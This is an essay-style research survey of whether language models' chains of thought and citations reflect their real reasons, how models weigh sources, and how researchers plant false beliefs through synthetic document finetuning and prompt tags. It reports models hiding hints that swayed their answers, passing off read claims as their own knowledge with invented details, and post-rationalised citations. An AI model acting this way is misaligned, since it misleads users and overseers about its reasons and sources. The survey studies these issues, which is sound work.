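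The 1977 paper drew many objections, including that its idea of a mental "process" was unclear. According to the encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion*, Wilson conceded in 2002 that the paper's claims had gone too far. *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Herbert Simon, 1980) is more optimistic. It argues that people's reports are reliable when they think aloud about what already has their attention, but unreliable when they have to infer how a process they never attended to works.

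A model writes its chain of thought before the answer and reads it while producing the answer, so a chain of thought looks more like thinking aloud than like an explanation given afterwards. That is a reason to expect it to be more informative than the model's account of how it added 36 and 59. But a person thinking aloud can still leave out an influence she hasn't noticed, and researchers have tested whether models do the same.

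### Hints that change the answer

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues planted influences in models' prompts, such as a suggested answer or worked examples in which the right option always had the same position. These influences changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their chains of thought. Because the researchers had planted the influences, they knew at least one cause that an honest and complete explanation should include.

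*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues that tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that had changed its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. Young then tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as an influence if the model switched from its original answer to the hinted one.

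This happened 10,276 times with the five kinds of hint he wrote into the prompt. He used two methods to decide whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain depended on the hint. In the other, a program searched for telltale words such as "professor", and three other models judged the chains without any.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the word search and three models |
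|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the prompt gives this answer as the key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The models differed widely. Claude judged that ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged 39.7% of the hints that had influenced it, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale 89.9%. Size explained little of this variation. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in the 2025 study. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, his judge used a broader standard, and the model may have changed in the meantime. So a percentage from one hint study can't serve as a general measure of a model's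 honesty about its reasons.

Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, working on logic puzzles, acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Models may be more likely to mention a hint that is strange or improper than one that simply helps, much as Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report only the causes that stand out.

A user who sees only the final answer learns even less. A simple word search found mentions of the hints in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, counted 10,506 cases where a model followed a hint to a wrong answer. In 55.4% of them, the chain of thought mentioned the hint but the final answer didn't, and in 11.8% neither mentioned it.

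Young describes the models as suppressing the information. This is a strong interpretation of the gap, because the prompts asked the models to select an answer, not explain it. A short answer leaves out most of what came before it. To show that a model conceals a hint, researchers would need to ask it what had influenced its answer, as Zhou and colleagues did with suggestions from users.

### What counts as an unfaithful explanation

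The two columns of Young's table differ because "acknowledge" can mean more than one thing. Suppose a model writes, "The professor prefers B. Let me check this myself," and then produces a weak argument for B. The word search counts this as an acknowledgement, but a judge checking whether the argument relies on the professor's opinion may not, because the model presents the argument as its own. For the professor hint, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points on the same replies.

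An explanation can also be false without leaving out a hint. The Transformer Circuits Thread paper gives three examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku:

- When the model had to find the square root of 0.64, the attribution graph showed that it really did use the square root of 64, as its written steps implied.
- When it had to find the cosine of 23,423, it claimed to use a calculator, although it had no access to one. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, so the model was apparently guessing.
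- When a user suggested that the final answer to a similar problem was 4, the model worked backwards. Its next step would be to multiply the cosine by 5, so it divided 4 by 5 and gave the cosine as 0.8.

Working backwards is the hardest of these to detect, because every written step leads properly to the next, so the researchers changed the answer the user suggested. In the square root problem, the model always reached the right answer, but in the cosine problem its steps changed to end at the new suggestion. Suppressing the internal features for 4, 5 or dividing by 5 also made the model less likely to write 0.8. These interventions are good evidence that the suggestion caused the written steps. But the method misses some of what happens inside the model, and the researchers already suspected what they would find in each example.

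Written steps can also be true but unnecessary. When Liu and colleagues cut off chains of thought partway, models often gave the right answer to school mathematics problems before it had appeared in the text, but they rarely did so on much harder competition problems. The written steps therefore seem to matter more when a problem is too hard for the model to solve internally. Even on easy problems, a model that could answer without the steps may still have used them. For the same reason, it is hard to tell whether a model used a document it didn't need.

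Whether a model's explanation is true of the world is a separate question. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had models improve computer programs and explain why their changes worked. In compiler optimisation, where the models could observe little of what determined the result, their actions often succeeded while their explanations named the wrong mechanism. In tuning the settings of a machine learning system, where they could observe more, their explanations were often right but their actions failed. The explanations were coherent in both cases. Chacón Sartori attributes the reversal to how much the models could observe, but the two tasks differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't establish this.

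Chacón Sartori's test checks the model's explanation against how the compiler works, not against how the model made its choice. A model might choose a setting because of a mistaken theory and then describe that theory accurately. Its explanation would be wrong about the compiler but right about its own reasons. Or it might give a correct theory that played no part in its choice. He therefore argues that understanding also requires a basing relation between the explanation and the action, so that the model acts because of the reasons it gives. Lehrer's lawyer lacked a basing relation for his belief if only the cards sustained it.

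### Opposite answers, similar reasons

Hint experiments test whether a model mentions an influence that researchers planted. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) examines whether a model's reasoning reflects how it chose between a document and its own memory. The study used 200 trivia questions, half about very famous subjects and half about very obscure ones, and paired each with a false document. It tested six models but counted them as eight, because Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were each tested with and without internal reasoning.

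The three prompts resembled those in his experiments on what determines which source a model follows when sources conflict. In the conversation prompt, the user presented a source that contradicted the model's original answer. The document-only prompt and the own-knowledge prompt told the model which source to use.

The model had to write its reasoning, rate its confidence from 1 to 5 and then give its final answer. Jeripity Venkata found 71 pairs of answers in which a model accepted the false claim under either the conversation prompt or the own-knowledge prompt and rejected it under the other. All 71 were about obscure subjects. The paper's title is slightly misleading, since the two answers in a pair came from separate conversations with different instructions. Jeripity Venkata also took the "original answer" in the conversation prompt from an earlier study and inserted it into the model's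 turn.

To compare the reasoning, he first deleted phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge". He then used a separate model to convert each text into numbers that represent its meaning, and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair. The average similarity was 0.784 for pairs with opposite answers, 0.817 for pairs with the same answer, and 0.140 for reasoning about unrelated questions. A second measure, based on shared wording, also showed a small difference between the first two groups.

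Jeripity Venkata concludes that most of a chain of thought states what the model knows about the subject, and that only a small part concerns the decision. In one of his examples, the false document called Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese astronomer, a politician. Claude mentioned Seki's astronomy, a comet he helped to discover and his guitar teaching in both replies. It leaned towards accepting the document in one reply and rejected it in the other, yet the two texts had a similarity of 0.916.

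The example also reveals a problem with the similarity measure. When Claude accepted the claim, it suggested that there might be another Tsutomu Seki who was a politician. When it rejected the claim, it wrote that being a politician didn't fit what it knew about him. This difference in reasoning bears directly on the answer, but it takes up only a sentence in a text that is mostly biography, which a truthful model would repeat whichever way it decided. The deleted phrases were also the ones in which Claude would say whether its answer came from the document or from memory. The high similarity therefore shows that most of the text doesn't reveal the decision, but it doesn't show that the stated reasons were false.

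There is also too little data to compare most of the models. GPT-4o was the only one whose reasoning became reliably less similar when its answer changed, and that result is based on 12 pairs. There were six pairs for Llama 4 Maverick and three for DeepSeek R1. When models with internal reasoning gave opposite answers, their internal text differed more (similarity 0.709) than the text shown to the user (0.787). Nearly all of this gap came from Gemini.

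### Confidence and false claims of memory

The confidence ratings carried some information about what the models knew. Among obscure subjects, confidence was unrelated to the subject's fame. But models were slightly more confident when they had known the answer before seeing any document. The correlation was 0.134, so prior knowledge accounts for about 2% of the variation in confidence. Lower confidence also made a model more likely to accept the false claim.

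Jeripity Venkata recommends that people who monitor models pay attention to expressed confidence instead of arguments. The correlation is too weak to rely on for a single answer. The correlation may not even reflect separate access to the model's knowledge, because the model rated its confidence after writing its reasoning. If that reasoning contained specific facts about the subject, a reader could also have predicted a high rating.

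The correlation between Claude's confidence and whether it accepted the false claim depended heavily on the prompts included. Across all three prompts, it was almost zero. On obscure subjects under the conversation and own-knowledge prompts, it was −0.587, so Claude was much less confident when it accepted the claim. Jeripity Venkata thinks that Claude often followed documents confidently when told to rely on its own knowledge, and that this cancelled the pattern. That can't be the whole explanation, since the −0.587 already includes some of those replies. The overall figure also includes the document-only prompt, where "confidence" meant confidence in the document, and this could hide a relationship that exists under the other prompts.

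Some models also presented what they had just read as independent knowledge. When Llama was asked about The Hague and given a document that placed it in Douglas County, it wrote that it had found a village of that name in Douglas County, Nebraska. According to Jeripity Venkata, no such village exists. When a document described something called "Load" as a platform game, Llama confirmed that there was such a video game. These are clear cases of false source reports, because the model took a claim from the document, presented it as something it had found or known for itself, and invented a detail to support it.

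A program that searched for phrases such as "I know" near the false claim flagged 15.2% of the replies in which Llama had accepted a false document, and 3.6% to 6.2% of such replies from the other models. A manual check found that about 40% of the flagged replies were false alarms, which lowers the rate to about 9% for Llama and 2% to 4% for the others. However, about two-thirds of all the replies that accepted a false claim must have come from the document-only prompt, which the models followed about 98% of the time. That prompt gives a model little reason to claim independent knowledge, so the rate under the other prompts could be considerably higher.

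The paper has a single author, and its references need checking. It attributes the 87.5% and 28.6% figures from Young's hint experiment to a "Kaan Yüksel" and lists the author of three other papers as "Others".

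## Does a model weigh a claim by its source?

When Llama presented a false document's claim about The Hague as its own finding, a user would have seen two sources for the claim, the document and the model, although the document was the only one. How far the user should believe the claim depends on how many independent sources support it and how reliable they are, so the origin of a claim is evidence about whether it is true. Models also have to judge how many independent, reliable sources a claim has when they read several web pages that agree, or learn a fact from thousands of training texts.

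### Why the source counts as evidence

Suppose a woman hears a rumour that the local factory will close, and gives it a probability of 0.1, which is odds of 1 to 9. The local newspaper then reports the closure. She thinks the paper is nine times likelier to print this report if the factory is closing than if it isn't. Bayes' rule gives her new odds:

odds after the report = odds before × (probability of the report if the claim is true ÷ probability of the report if it is false)

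The new odds are 1/9 × 9 = 1, or a probability of 0.5. If an equally reliable radio station investigates independently and reports the same thing, the odds become 1 × 9 = 9, or a probability of 0.9.

Now suppose the radio station reads out whatever the newspaper prints. Once the newspaper has run the story, the station will broadcast it whether or not the factory is closing. The ratio is 1, so the listener's belief should stay at 0.5. She hears the same words in both cases, but her belief should be 0.5 or 0.9 depending on where the station got the story.

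The station may also copy the newspaper only some of the time. Suppose it copies half of the time and otherwise investigates for itself, and that each outlet, when it investigates, reports a closure 90% of the time if it is real and 10% of the time if it isn't. Given the newspaper's story, the station will repeat it with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 if the story is true and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 if it is false. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.7, so her belief should rise to 0.63.

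Ignoring where reports come from can lead to large errors. Someone who read the newspaper's story and three copies of it, and counted all four as independent, would give the story a probability above 0.998 when the evidence supports only 0.5.

### How models respond to better and worse evidence

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested whether models' confidence changes as Bayes' rule requires. They gave two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, questions on science, trivia and school mathematics. Each question came with a supporting passage, which the researchers used language models to rewrite in several ways. One kind of rewrite, called coincidental evidence, kept the right answer but based it on a guess, a vague memory or faulty reasoning. The table shows GPT-4o's results on 200 science questions, using its stated confidence.

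| Passage in the prompt | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.925 | 73.0% |
| Original support | 0.986 | 91.5% |
| Half of the support | 0.948 | 82.0% |
| Support plus sentences that contradict it | 0.977 | 90.5% |
| Right answer reached by luck | 0.902 | 88.0% |
| Conflicting passage | 0.875 | 67.5% |
| Irrelevant passage | 0.861 | 70.0% |

Confidence rose with good support, as it should. It fell with irrelevant passages taken from other questions in the same collection, though these should have left it unchanged. When the irrelevant passages came from a different field, confidence and accuracy stayed closer to their levels without a passage.

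Kim and colleagues conclude that models often fail to lower their confidence in response to conflicting evidence. But they averaged the model's confidence in whichever answer it gave, while the rule concerns confidence in one particular answer. Suppose a model is 90% sure that animal cells get their energy from mitochondria, then reads a passage that says the energy comes from chloroplasts and answers "chloroplasts" with 80% confidence. The measured confidence falls by only 10 points, but the model's confidence in mitochondria is now at most 20%. The result would be the same for a model that ignored the passage and became slightly less sure of its original answer.

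The coincidental passages contain pure guesses, which are equally likely to name an answer whether or not it is right, so they should not affect anyone's confidence. GPT-4o's average confidence was slightly lower with these passages than with none, but its accuracy rose by 15 percentage points, so it must often have adopted the passage's answer. That may be reasonable for a model undecided between two answers, since even a vague memory is a weak hint. Adopting the passage's answer also always gave the right answer, because every coincidental passage contained it. A test of whether a model relies too much on guesses would also need to include wrong guesses.

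In school mathematics, the coincidental passages contained faulty working that ended in the right number. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 7.8% to 84.3%, and its confidence rose from 0.74 to 0.988 despite the faulty working. The stronger model, GPT-4o, improved in accuracy from 24% to 54%, but its confidence fell from 0.924 to 0.83, which suggests that it detected a problem with the working.

In a second test, the researchers compared pairs of passages that both contained the right answer to a science question. In some pairs, one passage came from an authoritative source and the other from an anonymous post. Other pairs contrasted recent findings with old ones, controlled experiments with casual observation, or detailed accounts with vague ones. Both models stated higher confidence with the stronger passage, but the probabilities of the words in their answers did not follow the same pattern.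 Accuracy did not always improve either, and when the models stated their confidence, they were less accurate with the authoritative source than with the anonymous post.

These results show that stated confidence moves in the right direction, but not whether it moves by the right amount. Checking the amount would require knowing how much more likely each kind of source is to make a claim when it is true than when it is false. The right direction isn't always obvious either. A recent article is better evidence than an old one about who is mayor, but a biology textbook from 1990 is about as good as a new one on what mitochondria do. A model that states more confidence when the claim about mitochondria comes from the newer textbook may be responding to the date whether or not it is relevant.

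### Named sources and repeated claims

A model might state more confidence in a claim attributed to an encyclopedia without being more inclined to accept it. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) therefore measured how naming a source affected the internal states of two models. They asked questions the models could answer, such as who manufactured a certain car, and put a false answer in the prompt. As each model reasoned, they repeatedly copied its internal state into a separate prompt that made the model describe what the state represented. Their score was how often these descriptions mentioned the true answer minus how often they mentioned the false one.

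| Prompt | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| False answer mentioned but not asserted | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| False answer asserted by an unreliable source, such as an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| False answer asserted without a source | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| False answer asserted by a reliable source, such as an encyclopedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |

Both models gave the false answer more weight when it came from a reliable source, but the choice of source changed the score by only 0.18 in Gemma and 0.07 in Llama. Asserting the false answer instead of just mentioning it changed the score about four times as much, by 0.69 in Gemma and 0.28 in Llama. A claim with no source had nearly the same effect as one attributed to an encyclopedia, so the models seem to treat an unsourced claim as reliable unless the prompt gives a reason not to.

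The score is not a probability. A model that reasons at length about why the encyclopedia must be wrong will also have the false answer in its internal state. But the score is somewhat related to the model's answers. When the researchers strengthened the internal pattern for the answer a model had not chosen, the model's preference moved towards that answer in 67% to 85% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

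*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tested how models handle contradictory claims from different kinds of sources, using invented facts so that the models could not rely on memory. Models consistently preferred the more credible sources, even when they had the option of not answering. But repeating a claim could reverse this preference, and instructions in the prompt were not enough to prevent this. This is the same mistake as counting a radio station's copy of a report as a second report. Further training largely taught the models to ignore repetition while keeping their preferences between sources, although the researchers don't know whether this would carry over to realistic settings.

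In the same experiments, when models were asked which sources they preferred, their answers often didn't match the sources they followed. A user therefore can't find out how a model weighs its sources just by asking it.

### "I believe" and "I know"

People often show how far they vouch for a claim by their choice of verb. Saying that Mary believes Sydney is the capital of Australia only reports her opinion, while saying that she knows Canberra is the capital also asserts that it is. A model that misses this distinction may treat a reported opinion as a fact.

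Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, tested 15 models on 13,000 questions about facts, beliefs and knowledge. For example, a user might write that he believes Sydney is the capital of Australia and then ask whether he believes it. The correct answer is yes, even though the belief is false. With false beliefs, the models were right 54.4% of the time when the user described his own belief, but 80.7% of the time when he described someone else's. The models also didn't reliably apply the rule that knowledge requires truth.

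A later version of the study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, covered 24 models. Nature Asia's press release, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), compares models released before GPT-4o (May 2024) with GPT-4o and its successors.

| Measure | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in verifying true statements | 84.8% | 91.1% |
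| Accuracy in verifying false statements | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| Less likely to acknowledge a user's belief if it was false | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Loss of accuracy on another person's belief | 15.5% | 1.6% |

The newer models were much better at recognising false statements and had almost no trouble identifying what Mary believed. But they were still much less likely to acknowledge a user's belief when it was false. They tended to correct the false claim instead of answering the question about the belief.

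The contrast between Mary and the user suggests that the newer models can represent a false belief, and that the problem is how they respond to the user. Developers train chat models to correct users' mistakes, which may lead the models to correct the user instead of answering the question. The correction is often welcome, but it is a poor answer to someone who wants an accurate record of what a patient believes. The study came out in November 2025, so its figures don't cover the leading models of 2026.

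### Planting a false belief

In all of these tests, the source was in the prompt. But most of what a model can state comes from training, and it can't go back to the training texts to check who made a claim. To study how those texts create beliefs, researchers have planted false beliefs, so that they know exactly where the beliefs came from.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The claims fell into four groups:

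- Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025.
- Others concerned earlier events and were false but conceivable, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022.
- Subtle technical falsehoods included the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air.
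- Blatant falsehoods included the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The real law is an inverse square.

For each claim, the researchers wrote a description several paragraphs long of a world in which it was true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences. They compared three ways of planting it:

1. **Prompting.** Another model wrote 20 persuasive instructions, and the researchers used the most effective one.
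2. **Editing the parameters.** A method called AlphaEdit changes what the model associates with a subject, for example replacing 350°F with 450°F as the best temperature for baking a cake.
3. **Synthetic document finetuning.** The researchers generated 40,000 documents that all treated the claim as true, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They trained the model on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

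A model may repeat a claim without believing it in any deeper sense. The researchers therefore measured what they call belief depth: whether the model uses the claim in other contexts, whether it stands by the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity for the claim resembles its activity for true statements.

### Using the claim and defending it

To test generality, the researchers gave the models tasks in which the claim mattered but was not mentioned. A model with the false belief about cakes might have to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's oven maintenance budget. Both prompting and synthetic documents led the models to use most of the false claims in these tasks. Parameter editing usually failed, often changing one consequence of a claim and leaving the rest unchanged.

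When the researchers challenged the models, prompted models often gave up the claim, while models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept it. In one test, the researchers wrote, "You were just finetuned on something false", and told the model to answer from common sense and first principles. In others, they asked it to find the error in a text that contained the claim, or had another model argue against the claim for four turns. The trained models sometimes tried to persuade the other model, using details from the invented world.

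Training a model to believe something is also different from getting it to pretend. When the researchers told a model that hadn't been trained on a claim to pretend it was true, the model kept up the pretence well on direct questions but much less well when they told it to examine its own reasoning. After training, Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, kept its planted beliefs at about the same rate even when it reasoned for up to 1,200 tokens. In one case, it noted that people commonly recommend 350°F for cakes but still chose the planted figure of 450°F.

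The warning about false training is close to a direct test of source monitoring, since it gives the model accurate information about where one of its beliefs came from. However, it doesn't identify the belief. If a model has no record of its beliefs' sources and can't tell which one is recent, the warning gives it reason to doubt each of them only very slightly, so keeping the planted belief could be reasonable. But the warning came immediately before a question about the planted claim, which strongly hinted at which belief it meant.

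The researchers also asked models what false information they had recently learned. After a simpler version of the training, some models named the planted subject, but they did so about as often when asked what true information they had recently learned. This was apparently because training had made the subject prominent, not because they recognised it as false. The final method added the ordinary web pages, along with a special tag at the start of each synthetic document, which removed nearly all of the models' ability to name the subject.

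Belief in blatant falsehoods was much less stable. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Under the working definition of belief, such a model believes the law in some contexts but not in others.

### Traces inside the model

The researchers next trained probes on general knowledge to tell from the model's internal activity whether a statement was true or false, then applied them to the planted claims. After either prompting or synthetic documents, the probes usually classified the false claim as true and the fact it replaced as false. The exceptions were mostly the blatant falsehoods.

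Prompted models passed this test and then gave up the same claims under pressure, so the researchers made it harder. They planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects on which they had planted nothing. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects to separate true statements from false ones, and tested it on the one left out. Without the planted truths, the probe could have succeeded by detecting synthetic training instead of falsehood.

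The linear probe identified most of the planted falsehoods, but it missed all of the false claims about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The claims it missed were plausible, and it could not distinguish the model's planted belief in them from genuine knowledge.

When a probe does find a difference, the model may still believe the claim. One probe turned out to respond partly to how normal a text seemed. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, so the probe may have picked up their style. This difference could be a trace of where the belief came from, but there is no evidence that the model itself used it to judge the claim.

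### Does training weigh its sources?

Slocum and colleagues varied the sources in the synthetic documents and found that training produced about the same strength of belief in each case. The claim was supported by real, well-known people and institutions in one version and by fictional but believable ones in another, while a third version had no names or other signs of authority. A careful reader, though, would give more weight to a claim from a respected university than to the same claim from an unnamed source. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so it is unclear which change was responsible.

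An earlier experiment seems to show the opposite. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) trained Pythia, an open 2.8-billion-parameter model, on facts about famous people whose names they had replaced with random strings. Some training texts defined these aliases, for example by linking "xyz" to Cleopatra. Every definition began with one of two tags, also random strings, which stood for two sources.

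In the first stage, the model was also trained on questions and answers about the aliases. If a definition with the reliable tag linked "xyz" to Cleopatra, the answers about "xyz" fitted Cleopatra. If a definition had the unreliable tag, the answers never fitted the person it named. In the second stage, the model was trained only on new definitions, with no questions to show which were right. When the researchers then asked what the new aliases' owners did or where they were born, the model was still more likely to answer as if a definition were true if it had the reliable tag.

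The tags were meaningless strings, so the model must have learned the difference from the first stage. The effect was small but consistent over 20 repetitions with different aliases and tags. It grew when the tags predicted accuracy more reliably, and in larger models.

The model may have learned mainly to distrust the unreliable source rather than to trust the reliable one. When the researchers asked directly whose name an alias stood for, the model did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this result, and it reversed when they combined the two stages of training.

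The two studies' results are compatible because they tested different things. Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave the model a record of which source was accurate. Slocum and colleagues changed the names inside documents, and a name in a document is weak evidence of who wrote it. False stories often cite real universities, so a model may have learned from ordinary training that such names say little about whether a text is true. Model size can't explain the difference, since the larger model should have shown the stronger effect.

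The number of documents making a claim may matter even more than their source. Suppose a learner treats 40,000 documents as independent, and each is only 1.001 times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. Together they multiply the odds that the claim is true by 1.001 to the power of 40,000, or about 2 × 10¹⁷. That would overwhelm almost any initial doubt, so the learner would be hardly more confident if having a famous professor as the source raised the ratio for each document to 1.002. Training does not literally apply Bayes' rule, but the example shows how a small preference for reliable sources could have no visible effect.

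All 40,000 documents also came from one description written by the researchers. A reader who knew this would count them as one report at most, and would give that report no weight because the researchers chose the claim for being false. Training on the documents still had a large effect on the model. Most false beliefs emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. For the more plausible claims, training repeatedly on a much smaller set of documents worked about as well as training on 40,000 different ones, for the same total amount of training.

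Paraphrases of the original description worked about as well as documents of many kinds on direct questions, but the varied documents made the model much better at using the claim elsewhere. Agreement between different kinds of texts is usually a sign that several people have reached the same conclusion, though here one program had produced all the different kinds.

The initial plausibility of a claim also mattered, as one would expect from Bayes' rule. The probability that the untrained model assigned to each false claim, relative to the truth, explained about 60% of the variation between claims in most of the tests. In this experiment, the effect of training therefore depended on how plausible a claim was and how much text supported it, but hardly at all on the source named in the text. A direct way to reconcile the two studies would be to train a model on a few documents from a source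 with a good record and contradictory ones from a source with a bad record, then add more of both until the source no longer made a difference.

### Planting a belief through the prompt

Synthetic document finetuning requires new training for every set of claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe any claim placed in a special "facts" tag in its prompt. One purpose is to test how models behave when they wrongly believe, for example, that nobody is evaluating them.

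The researchers generated about 10,000 false claims and 200 to 500 documents for each. During training, every document followed a prompt that contained its claim inside the tag. Afterwards, they placed new claims in the tag and questioned the model as usual. They counted a response as showing belief only if the model acted on the claim without naming the prompt as its source. Qwen3-8B's belief rate on simple questions rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

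The original model scored so low mainly because, when it followed a claim, it almost always gave the claim's source. Training removed these accurate source reports. The trained model presented the claim as its own knowledge, sometimes invented authorities to support it, and dismissed the true account as outdated. The researchers did this on purpose, but the result shows that a model can learn to pass off what it has just read as knowledge it already had.

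The effect was weaker for events after the model's training data ended. The model had no memories of those events, and it tended to name the prompt as the source. This fits a model that infers a claim's source by checking whether it could already have known the claim, although the study did not test how the model identified sources.

In some tests, such as estimating a quantity that depended on the claim, the trained model came close to models trained on documents about that one claim, but it was much more likely to abandon the claim when a user pushed back. After further training that rewarded it for acting on the claim and never mentioning the tag, it matched those models on some tests but still abandoned the claim more often when a user pushed back.

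Sutradhar and Roger also examined the model with a Jacobian lens, a method that translates internal activity into the words it makes more likely. They counted how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared. These words were common when the original model processed a false claim. When the trained model processed a false claim in the tag, they were about as rare as for true statements.

They warn that the reward-based training makes their measurements harder to trust, because it rewarded the model for the behaviour they used as evidence of belief. A model could earn that reward merely by learning not to mention the tag. The lens results are less affected by this problem, because the training didn't reward the model for its internal activity and the counts of words such as "false" were already low before that stage. But the absence of these words may only mean that the model has stopped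 assessing the claim. The model still distinguished real people and places from invented ones nearly as well as before, so it had not simply lost the general ability to tell what is real.

### Is a deep belief knowledge?

A model that believes cakes bake best at 450°F may pass every test of belief depth, but it doesn't know this, because the claim is false. Slocum and colleagues also planted 20 true claims alongside the false ones. Suppose one of these was new to the model, and after training the model used it in its reasoning, defended it under pressure and represented it like any other fact. It is harder to say whether the model would then know the claim.

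For an externalist, whether the belief counts as knowledge depends on how reliable the process that produced it was. The training can be described as finetuning on generated documents, which is unreliable in general because it would have planted a plausible falsehood just as firmly. It can also be described as finetuning by a researcher who plants only truths, which is perfectly reliable, so the generality problem arises again.

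Internalists face a different difficulty, because their view implies that a model is equally justified in holding a plausible false belief and a piece of knowledge if the two are alike inside the model. The two then differ only in where they came from and whether they are true, and the model may have no way to check either. The probes show that belief depth isn't a reliable sign of whether a belief came from evidence or from an invention. They don't establish that the two kinds of belief are exactly alike, since they tested only for linear differences in one small model.

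A planted belief can fit with many others and survive objections only because its supporting reasons were planted with it. This weakens the argument that a belief is justified by doing both. For example, one generated training text claims that baking a cake at 450°F gives it a perfect dark crust and makes it rise quickly and evenly. A model that defends the temperature by citing the crust and the rise seems to have three pieces of evidence that support one another, but all three come from the same invented description.

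## Do citations and stored sources solve the problem?

A model trained on thousands of documents derived from one invented description can't look up their shared origin. The software around a model can record sources, for example by logging the address of each web page it fetches. Search assistants use retrieval with citations for this purpose, and some experimental systems also store individual claims, each labeled with its source.

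### How retrieval with citations works

In retrieval-augmented generation, software splits a collection of documents into short passages and indexes them. When a user asks a question, a search program picks the best-matching passages, perhaps five, numbers them and adds them to the prompt. The model writes an answer, and a bracketed number after each sentence points to a passage.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish three ways of producing the citations:

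- The model answers without any documents, and software then searches for one that supports the answer.
- The model reads some passages and answers, and a separate search afterwards supplies the citations.
- The model writes the citations along with the answer.

The first two methods add citations after the model has written its answer, so those citations cannot reflect how the model produced it. Citations from the third method might, but they are not guaranteed to.

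Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Germany, and has one passage that states it is Berlin and another that praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model answers "Berlin", a citation to the first passage is correct, but Wallat and colleagues call it faithful only if the passage also helped to cause the answer. If the model instead recalled "Berlin" and then picked a passage that agreed, they call this post-rationalization. A reader who opens the passage can't tell these cases apart, because it supports the answer in both. Checking the passage would only reveal an incorrect citation, such as one to the nightlife passage.

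### Moving a citation with four words

Wallat and colleagues reasoned that if a citation reflects where an answer came from, adding irrelevant text elsewhere shouldn't change the citation. They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers. They copied a few words from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of another document and asked the question again. When the model repeated the statement, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

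These rates lack a comparison with how often the model would have cited the passages anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added one when they repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the model had already cited a passage for another sentence, the altered passage appeared somewhere in the new answer's citations 79% to 90% of the time, compared with 100% without the added words. The 55% for Command R+ could also include citations that the model would have made anyway, depending on how the researchers matched citations to statements. For relevant but uncited passages, the comparison rate is zero, because deleting the added words restores the original prompt and the model gives its original answer, which didn't cite them.

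In one of their examples, Qwen correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's plot summary, even though the article was still in the prompt.

Citations moved in this way for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of the cited sentences on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 2.9% on questions about other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results as one in seven, but the combined total is 145 of 1,123, closer to one in eight.

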